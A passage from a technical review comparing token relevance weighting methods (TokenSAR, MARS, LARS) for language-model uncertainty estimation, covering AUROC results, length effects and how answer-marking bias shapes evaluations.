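| Gemma-7B | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.753 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.728 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.806 |

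For single answers, TokenSAR has a higher AUROC than equal weights with every model, by 0.025 to 0.073 on TriviaQA, 0.016 to 0.033 on Natural Questions, and 0.006 to 0.032 on Web Questions. The TriviaQA gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 9,000 questions each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.006, and comparing two scores on the same answers cancels some of that noise. These gains also agree with the original TokenSAR experiments, in which Duan and colleagues found a lead of 0.034 over equal weights on instruction-tuned models.

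MARS did worse than in its own paper. Its average gain for single answers was 0.025 on TriviaQA, 0.008 on Natural Questions and 0.001 on Web Questions. Bakman and colleagues had reported 0.049, 0.024 and 0.013 on what appear to be the same three question sets. With Llama-2-13B, MARS scored below equal weighting on all three sets, by 0.014 to 0.017.

A faulty implementation is an unlikely cause, since mostly the same people ran both tests. But the models and the prompt changed. The MARS paper's prompt showed the models full-sentence answers, while the LARS paper's prompt only asked for one sentence. The base version of Llama-2-13B had the largest single-answer gain on TriviaQA in the MARS paper, but its chat version had the worst result in the LARS paper's test.

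The MARS importance model was not trained on answers from the chat version of Llama-2-13B and may handle their phrasing badly. But it was not trained on answers from Llama-3-8B either, and MARS still improved AUROC by 0.051 for that model, so a model's absence from the training data does not by itself predict that MARS will fail on it.

Across the three question sets and five models, TokenSAR has the higher single-answer AUROC in eleven pairings and MARS in three, with one tie. This is surprising because only MARS picked out the building's name in the Burj Khalifa example. Evidently, how sensible the weights look to a reader is a poor guide to how well a score ranks answers. Plain mean surprisal also makes up half of the final MARS score, which limits how much MARS can gain. This limit can't explain why MARS did worse with Llama-2-13B, since mixing in the mean only softens the effect of bad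 weights.

On TriviaQA, TokenSAR helped most on the two models that scored lowest with equal weights. The gains were 0.060 for Gemma-7B and 0.073 for Llama-2-13B, and at most 0.050 for the other models. If these two models gave wordier answers, that could explain both their low baselines and their large gains. Comparing each model's gain with the length of its answers would test this.

### Why grouping removes most of the gain

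The same weights hardly change the AUROC when they are used inside semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, TokenSAR raises it by 0.001 to 0.006, and MARS changes it by between −0.006 and 0.002. On Natural Questions, MARS lowers it for four of the five models, by up to 0.010, and TokenSAR lowers it for two. When Yaldiz and colleagues translated TriviaQA into Turkish, German and Spanish, TokenSAR raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.003 to 0.005, and MARS did not raise it.

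The grouping in semantic entropy, rather than the sampling, removes most of the benefit of the weights. Ordinary entropy also samples answers but does not group them, and on TriviaQA the weights improved it about as much as they improved scores for single answers. TokenSAR raised the average AUROC of ordinary entropy from 0.696 to 0.743, and MARS raised it to 0.725.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose all K sampled answers have the same weighted score U and fall into m groups of equal size. Each group then has a total probability of (K/m) × e^(−U). Taking the plain average of −ln P(c | x) over the groups, as Yaldiz and colleagues do, gives

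SE = U + ln m − ln K

K is the same for every question, so only U and the number of groups affect how the questions rank. Going from one group to two adds 0.69 to the score, and going from one to five adds 1.61. In the invented replies about the capital of Australia, full relevance weighting changed the scores by only 0.45 and 0.59, even though the probabilities and weights were chosen to make the effect large. The number of groups will therefore usually affect the ranking more than the weights do, and the weights will mostly affect the order of questions with the same number of groups. This should roughly hold for real data too, although real groups differ in size and real answers differ in probability.

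In the original TokenSAR paper, Duan and colleagues found that SAR, which puts TokenSAR inside SentSAR, beat plain SentSAR on pretrained models, but this comparison mixed the effect of the token weights with the effect of adjusting for length. In the LARS experiments, Yaldiz and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by running SentSAR with length-normalized probabilities. That version averaged 0.782 on TriviaQA and 0.686 on Web Questions, while SAR averaged 0.793 and 0.688. The token weights do contribute to SAR, but these small gains suggest that adjusting for length produced most of its lead in the original tests.

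On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with equal weights averages 0.798, compared with 0.740 for TokenSAR with a single answer. There is therefore little reason to add relevance weights when a system can sample five answers and compare them. The weights are more useful when it can generate only one answer to each question.

### Short answers leave little to reweight

Lin and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on TriviaQA, but their prompt showed the models a one-word answer. TokenSAR and the length-normalized score differed in AUROC by no more than 0.001 for any of the three models. With Llama-2-13B, the AUROC was 0.8791 for TokenSAR, 0.8786 for the length-normalized score and 0.8819 for the probability without length normalization.

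TokenSAR did better on Natural Questions, where some of the example answers are several words long. It raised the AUROC from 71.06 to 72.61 with Mistral-7B and from 69.48 to 70.43 with LLaMA-2-13B, but by only 0.07 points with Gemma-7B. Across all nine model-dataset pairs, TokenSAR beat the length-normalized score in eight and the better of the two unweighted scores in six.

The effect of answer length is easy to see when an answer has just two tokens. The general formula for the change in the score reduces to

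U − s̄ = (w₁ − ½)(s₁ − s₂)

If the first piece of a name has a surprisal of 1.0, the second has 0.1, and the first gets 60% of the weight, the score is only 0.09 higher than with equal weights. The weights would have to be very uneven to change the score much, and uneven weights would have no clear benefit, since both pieces belong to the answer.

The AUROCs themselves differ even more between the two papers than the gains do. For these three model families, the length-normalized score has an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 in the LARS paper and about 0.88 in the CSL paper. Even with TokenSAR, the one-sentence answers reach only 0.69 to 0.75. If the form of the answers is the main cause, asking the model for a bare answer would improve the ranking far more than reweighting the tokens in a sentence.

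The two papers differ in other ways, however. Yaldiz and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, while Lin and colleagues give only their models' families and sizes. The groups also marked answers differently. A cleaner test would be to ask one model the same questions twice, once for a bare answer and once for a sentence, and mark both sets the same way.

Lin and colleagues may also have tested a variant of TokenSAR. Their description of the method leaves out the question. If their code does too, the judge had less context than in the original method, which could have reduced the gains.

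The LM-Polygraph benchmark gives TokenSAR the least support. Vashurin and colleagues used base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, which have no instruction tuning, and gave them five worked examples before each TriviaQA question. They graded answers with AlignScore, a model that checks whether the reply supports the reference answer, and computed PRR up to 50% rejection. On TriviaQA, TokenSAR had a PRR of 0.62 with Mistral and 0.53 with Stable LM, both 0.02 below perplexity. TokenSAR and perplexity tied on CoQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

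In the LARS paper, by contrast, TokenSAR raised the PRR of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA from 0.533 to 0.584. PRR depends on the range of rejection, so the levels may not be comparable, but the direction of the change also differs. This again fits the idea that weighting helps with answers written as sentences and does little for bare answers.

Some of the ties may come from LM-Polygraph's handling of long inputs. An input of more than about 250 tokens could push the answer past the similarity model's limit and make the weights equal. CoQA inputs average 406 tokens, and an MMLU question with five worked examples is also well over 250. TriviaQA questions average only 19 tokens, so they should fit even with five examples. TriviaQA is also the only one of the three datasets where TokenSAR and perplexity differ.

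The benchmark's summarization test doesn't fit this explanation, because TokenSAR and perplexity get very different results there even though the news articles average 544 tokens. Short answers could also produce ties without any truncation. Printing the weights for a sample of CoQA answers would show whether the benchmark tested relevance weighting on that dataset at all.

### The unweighted score to beat

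Most papers on relevance weights measure their gains against the length-normalized score. Vashurin and colleagues point out that the output's probability, not divided by length, is hard to beat when outputs are short, and that many studies neglect it. In their benchmark, it beat TokenSAR on CoQA by 0.04 PRR with both models, and on TriviaQA by 0.01 with one and 0.03 with the other. On MMLU, where reference answers average only three tokens, it tied with TokenSAR for Mistral and led by 0.11 for Stable LM, so dividing by length can apparently matter even when there is almost no filler.

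But the undivided probability isn't always the stronger baseline. In Lin and colleagues' tests, TokenSAR beat it by about 2 points on CoQA and nearly 4 on Natural Questions. The two groups reached opposite conclusions on CoQA, but they used different models, prompts and ways of marking answers, so a user can't choose a baseline from the dataset alone.

The best evidence for TokenSAR is an average gain of 0.030 over equal weights on one-sentence answers, but Yaldiz and colleagues did not test the undivided probability. Filler might hurt that score badly, since every unusual word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. The score might also do well if wrong answers tend to be longer. A user could find out which of the three scores works best for a particular system by grading a few hundred answers and computing each score on them, without generating any more text.

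*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge* (2025) compares 27 uncertainty scores for deciding when a model should look something up before answering. SAR is among the five best, but so are the mean and the maximum of the token entropies, which use no relevance weights. SAR's place in the top five is therefore no evidence that its relevance weights made the difference.

*U-Space* (2026) tests more recent models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) on a mix of TriviaQA, mathematics and exam questions. SentSAR, which has no token weights, does worse in these tests than both semantic entropy and TokUR, a score that needs several passes through the model. The length of the generated text alone has an AUROC of 0.701, 0.677 and 0.678 on the three models, and several methods score well largely because they track that length. A test of relevance weights on models like these should therefore include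 length as a baseline, since a weighted score could otherwise look useful for information that a token count already provides.

### LARS with images and retrieved passages

Binz and colleagues tested LARS on models and questions far from those it was trained on, as a baseline for LeMUQ, their extension of LARS. They mention TokenSAR and MARS only as background, so their results concern the learned score alone.

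They tested LLaVA1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on two question sets, Encyclopedic VQA and InfoSeek, with three ways of finding passages, making twelve combinations with 2,000 test questions each. They first ran LARS with its published weights, which were trained on text questions. They then trained it further on about 15,000 questions for each combination. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the combinations tested.

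| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, ten sampled answers | 0.752 |
| LARS, published weights | 0.730 |
| LARS, retrained on the same combination | 0.843 |
| LARS, retrained with a different way of finding passages | 0.835 |
| LARS, retrained on the other language model | 0.778 |
| LARS, retrained on the other question set | 0.709 |

With its published weights, LARS beats predictive entropy in only five of the twelve combinations. It does slightly better on InfoSeek (0.771 compared with 0.765) and clearly worse on Encyclopedic VQA (0.689 compared with 0.740). LARS is still more efficient, since it scores one answer while predictive entropy needs ten. But without new labels, it doesn't keep the large lead it had on trivia questions.

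Retraining restores the lead in all twelve combinations. Much of the improvement remains when the system finds passages differently, and some remains when the language model changes. Changing the question set removes the improvement, much as moving from trivia to arithmetic removed most of the gain in the original LARS experiments.

Retraining LARS on the other question set can make it worse. For LLaVA, retraining lowers the average AUROC from 0.725 with the published weights to 0.662, but for Qwen it raises the average from 0.735 to 0.756. Each combination has fewer than 350 correct answers, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the averages are more reliable than any one result.

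Good passages can make the task harder for a score that relies on token probabilities. LARS with its published weights averages 0.74 without a passage and 0.69 with the passage that contains the answer. Binz and colleagues observe a similar drop in other standard methods as the passages become more reliable. A passage can raise the model's confidence in whatever it writes, including wrong answers. Relevance weights would not help if every token in a wrong answer became probable.

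The way Binz and colleagues marked answers may exaggerate the benefit of retraining. They count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, but their prompt allows a single word or a short sentence. If the reference is "Canary Islands", then "It lives in the Canary Islands" is marked wrong. A network trained on these labels could improve its AUROC by learning to assign lower uncertainty to bare names, however uncertain the model was. Predictive entropy isn't trained on labels, so it couldn't improve this way. Marking the same answers by meaning would show how much of the 0.091 gain over predictive entropy remains.

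## Long answers, reasoning and how correctness is marked

Relevance weights should help most on long answers, because those contain the most filler. But a long answer usually makes several claims, and weights tied to the question can hide uncertainty about a false one. Suppose the question is where George Orwell was born, and the model's answer is that he was born in Motihari and died in Paris in 1950. He died in London. Suppose also that the surprisals are 0.2 for "Motihari", 2.5 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "1950", and ignore the other words. Equal weights give a score of 0.93. If a relevance judge gives "Motihari" 80% of the weight and the other two words 10% each, the score falls to 0.42, even though "Paris", the only wrong word, has a high surprisal.

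Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a grader checks only the birthplace, the reply is correct and the lower uncertainty score is better. But someone who relies on the whole reply needs the higher score.

When a model answers an open request such as "Who was George Orwell?", every claim in the reply is relevant, so a relevance judge has little basis for weighting one above another. One doubtful word also barely changes an average over many tokens. If 199 tokens have a surprisal of 0.1 and one has a surprisal of 3, the mean is only about 0.11. A single number also can't show which claim is doubtful, and the HalluEntity results suggest that scoring each entity separately solves this only in part.

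### Arithmetic problems

Side claims are not a problem in school mathematics, because each question has one final answer. Yaldiz and colleagues included GSM8K in their LARS experiments, and the table shows the AUROCs for single answers.

| Model | Equal weights | MARS | TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.619 |
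| Gemma-7B | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.615 | 0.562 | 0.636 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 |

TokenSAR has a higher AUROC than equal weights with every model, by 0.028 on average. This is close to its average gain of 0.030 on short factual questions, so the weights are no more useful for arithmetic. With roughly 1,300 test problems, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.015 to 0.02, so the fact that every model improves is better evidence than any single gain. MARS lowers the average slightly. Its worst result is with Llama-2-13B, on which it also did badly in the trivia tests.

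Even the better scores are of limited use. For Llama-2-7B, Yaldiz and colleagues report a PRR of 0.031 with equal weights and 0.045 with TokenSAR, so discarding answers by either score is barely better than discarding them at random. When used within semantic entropy, TokenSAR raises the average AUROC from 0.577 to 0.584, and MARS leaves it unchanged.

One likely reason is that the final number often doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty about earlier steps. Suppose a problem requires subtracting 12 from 60, and the model adds them instead. Once it has written "60 + 12 =", it will give "72" a high probability. Giving the final number more weight leaves less for the plus sign, where the model might have been unsure.

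*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that fit this account. Its method makes small random changes to the parameters in a model's attention layers and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction at each token. In a problem about the difference between two delivery workers' pay, the model writes 7,200 − 9,600 instead of 9,600 − 7,200, and its uncertainty rises sharply at the reversal and again at the minus sign in the final result. In another wrong solution, the model ignores a condition and uses an age of 45 instead of 52, and its uncertainty is high at "45". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often uncertainty at an intermediate step reveals the error.

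### What dividing by length discards

Weights that sum to 1 also remove any information in the length of an answer. If every token has a surprisal of 0.05, a 100-token solution and a 300-token solution both score 0.05 whatever the weights, although their total surprisals are 5 and 15.

This loss can be severe for reasoning problems. Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by its log-likelihood (its surprisal with the sign reversed), with and without dividing by length, and by its number of tokens alone. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and DeepScaleR, a harder collection. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.2-1B.

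| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, divided by length | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| Log-likelihood, undivided | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| TokUR total uncertainty, divided by length | 0.571 | 0.709 | 0.562 |
| TokUR total uncertainty, undivided | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.836 |

Wrong solutions tended to be longer, so counting tokens beats the length-normalized score by more than 0.20 AUROC on the two harder sets. Length also matters for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the length normalization raises AUROC from 0.554 to 0.814 on MATH500 and from 0.722 to 0.800 on GSM8K. These differences are far larger than any gain from TokenSAR or MARS over equal weights. In the attention-chain experiments, too, the probability of the whole response ranked mathematics answers better than any selection of its tokens.

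The size of TokUR's lead also depends on the baseline. The paper's main comparison pits undivided TokUR against divided log-likelihood, and TokUR leads by 25 points on MATH500 with the smaller model. The lead is 1.3 points when log-likelihood is also undivided.

Some scores need to be divided by the number of tokens. Self-Certainty measures how far each prediction is from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so summing it over tokens makes long solutions look more certain. On MATH500, its AUROC is 0.712 with the division and 0.238 without it. Reversing the undivided ranking would give 0.762, almost exactly the AUROC of length alone, so the sum mostly reflects length.

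Length may predict errors mainly because harder problems get longer answers. The prompt in these experiments strengthens that link, because it asks for a brief solution when a problem takes at most two steps and a step-by-step format otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also sorted 5,500 problems by how often another model failed them in ten attempts. TokUR's AUROC stayed above 0.5 at every level of difficulty but tended to fall as the problems got harder. TokUR therefore provides some information about correctness beyond difficulty, though this test did not cover length or plain log-likelihood.

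Solutions to the same problem share its difficulty, so difficulty can't help to choose among them. For this task, Zhang and colleagues divide TokUR by length to reduce length bias. They sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem with the smaller model and kept only the top tenth by score. Accuracy was 50.3% with TokUR's total uncertainty and 47.1% with log-likelihood, compared with 44.4% for the model's single most likely solution.

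A score can use both relevance weights and length. Multiplying a weighted score by the number of tokens would restore the effect of length, and Wang and colleagues' medical method has a similar effect when it doesn't normalize its relevance values. The *TokUR* experiments don't test this combination. They include SAR only in an adapted form that has the model check the same solution several times and then compares the checks.

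### Realistic conditions and long-form text

A score must also work with a fixed cut-off, imperfect questions and replies several paragraphs long. Bakman and colleagues examined these conditions in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, the study that found LARS's cut-offs unreliable on new kinds of question. They tested 19 scores, including MARS, SAR and LARS but not TokenSAR on its own, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

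MARS did well when cut-offs were set to catch a target share of wrong answers. The table shows how far the share of wrong TriviaQA answers caught was from the target, on average, in percentage points.

| Score | Llama-3-8B, cut-offs from Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B, cut-offs from GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, cut-offs from Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini, cut-offs from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized | 9.3 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
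| MARS | 2.5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| SAR | 5.9 | 10.7 | 2.3 | 7.7 |

Only MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity kept the gap below 10 points in every test. A possible explanation for MARS's result is that the amount of filler differs between datasets, which shifts the mean surprisal, and MARS partly removes that shift. However, MARS's advantage over equal weights is clear only for Llama-3-8B. A benefit of this kind can't show up in AUROC.

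PRR also changed little for most scores when Bakman and colleagues altered one or two characters in each question or put three earlier questions and answers in front of it. Telling the model to answer confidently lowered PRR more, particularly for probability-based scores with GPT-4o-mini. Relevance weights offer no obvious protection against this, since the weighted scores use the same token probabilities.

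For long-form text, the study used 50 questions from each of two datasets: FactScore-Bio, which asks for biographies, and LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics. GPT-4o-mini split the replies into claims, and a fact-checking procedure supplied the marks. Bakman and colleagues then tried three ways of applying short-answer scores to a claim:

1. Treat the claim as the answer to the original question.
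2. Have the model write a question that the claim answers, and score the claim as the answer to it.
3. Have the model write such a question and answer it afresh, then score the new answer. If it disagrees with the claim, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

The third approach generally worked best and the first worst. Averaging over five questions per claim usually improved results further. Unlike a request for a biography, a specific question also provides a way to tell the answer from the filler when assigning relevance weights.

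The third approach also benefits from its rule about disagreement, which is a consistency check and would separate some true claims from false ones even if every remaining claim had the same score. The gain therefore can't all come from better use of token probabilities. PRR remained noticeably lower than on TriviaQA, despite the extra questions and answers.

Combining scores worked better on short answers. Bakman and colleagues used 100 TriviaQA answers to put all 19 scores on a common scale, then averaged them. With GPT-4o-mini, the average reached a PRR of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single score. On GSM8K, the same kind of average reached 0.67, slightly below the best single score at 0.69, but a linear combination fitted to calibrated scores reached 0.72. A system could add length to such a combination and use labelled answers to set the weight given to length.

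### When the marker is biased by length

All of these comparisons depend on who or what marks the answers. If a marker wrongly rejects long answers, an uncertainty score can look good just because it rises with length. Here is an invented case with four replies of equal importance, two short and two long.

| Reply | Correct? | Biased marker | Uncertainty from length alone | Uncertainty from an ideal score |
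|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Long | Yes | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Short | No | Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Long | No | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

With accurate marks, length has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the ideal score has an AUROC of 1. Both have an AUROC of 0.83 with the biased marks, so a single kind of marking error is enough to make length look as good as the ideal score.

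Rouge-L, the word-overlap measure behind the original TokenSAR results, has this bias. Its usual form, F1, balances the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply against the share of the reply's words that match the reference. If a reply of n words contains the whole reference of r words, then

F1 = 2r / (r + n)

When the reference answer is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra" scores 1. "That would be Canberra" scores 0.40, which passes a threshold of 0.3 but fails one of 0.5. "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.25 and fails both. The threshold therefore acts partly as a limit on length. A variant that measures only recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, avoids this limit but would also accept "Sydney or Canberra".

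In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) measured how the method of marking answers affects the evaluation of uncertainty scores. They tested seven marking methods and eight uncertainty scores on four models and four sets of questions, prompting the models for one brief but complete sentence. They also collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. AlignScore and a large language model acting as judge agreed best with the human judgements. Agreement for Rouge-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

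Changing the marking method also changed how the uncertainty scores ranked. Answer length alone was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when they were marked by the language-model judge or AlignScore. Perplexity and the probability not divided by length changed rank too. Santilli and colleagues did not test TokenSAR or MARS, so it is unknown how much the marking method affects relevance-weighted scores.

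They also prove that marking errors don't change the expected ranking if the marker is better than chance and its errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score once the true correctness is known. These errors still pull every AUROC toward 0.5. The measured AUROC is too high if wrong answers with low uncertainty are more likely to be marked right, and too low if those with high uncertainty are.

This result helps in interpreting the *TokUR* experiments, which compare final answers numerically and symbolically, so a correct solution doesn't lose marks for being long. The strong effect of length there is probably real, although a solution that never reaches a final answer would also count as wrong and might be among the longest. AlignScore was also nearly independent of length, so length bias probably doesn't explain why the undivided probability beat TokenSAR on CoQA in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

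### What the marker could do to relevance weights

In Duan and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, TokenSAR beat equal weights by 0.034 when answers were marked by Rouge-L with a threshold of 0.5. This marking method could have inflated the gain. Predictable filler lowers the mean surprisal of a long answer, so equal weights can make a long correct answer look certain while Rouge-L marks it wrong. The uncertainty score then appears to be mistaken. Relevance weights reduce the filler's influence, which makes this apparent mistake less likely.

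Unusual wording could have the opposite effect. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words may both raise an uncertainty score and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A score that counts every word would then appear to predict errors when it was only detecting unusual phrasing. Weights that ignore phrasing would lose this false advantage, so Rouge-L would understate their benefit.

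TokenSAR's gain is unlikely to come entirely from marking answers with Rouge-L. The LARS experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, and TokenSAR still gained an average of 0.030 on short factual questions. This is similar to its gain under Rouge-L, though the models and questions differ.

Marking bias could affect LARS differently, because the same judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied both its training labels and its test marks. The network could learn which wrong answers GPT-3.5-turbo tends to accept and then score better by predicting those mistakes. The judge's marks rarely differed from a human checker's, which limits how large this effect could be. Testing LARS with marks from a different judge would show how much of its lead depends on using the same judge for training and testing.

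### Choosing a favorable marker

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could improve a score's apparent rank just by choosing the marker. For each of 14 scores, they counted how often it ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first with the average of several language-model judges as a reference, then with whichever marker favored that score most.

| Score | Share of tests in the top three, averaged judges | Share in the top three, most favorable marker |
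|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| SAR | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| SentSAR | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Undivided surprisal of the most likely answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy, undivided | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |

If the ranking were random, each score would be in the top three about 21% of the time. TokenSAR was there 6% of the time, and no choice of marker raised that. A favorable marker more than tripled perplexity's share, so a paper that used one could make TokenSAR look much worse by comparison. Answer length did better than chance even with the averaged judges, which differs from Santilli and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models and questions, so length may carry real information in some factual tests as well.

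A single judge also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that an AUROC based on one judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than TokenSAR's average gain. Four judges roughly halve that deviation, and going beyond about ten brings little further benefit. Part of the noise cancels when two scores are evaluated against the same marks, so a gain of 0.03 can still be real.

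To avoid approximate marking, Ielanskyi and colleagues added programming tasks with automatic tests and writing tasks with exact constraints. They also tested whether uncertainty scores rise for unanswerable questions or passages with shuffled words. They combined the results using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, treating each experiment as a match between two scores. They conclude that weighting tokens by semantic importance "appears to be counterproductive in most settings."

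The harm attributed to relevance may instead come from length normalization, because the drop from SentSAR to SAR in the table combines the effects of token weights and length normalization. Ielanskyi and colleagues themselves report that length normalization hurt in nearly every setting except the shuffled passages. Their question-answering results are less consistent, since length-normalized semantic entropy reached the top three far more often than the version without length normalization. When Yaldiz and colleagues separated the two effects, the token weights helped slightly.
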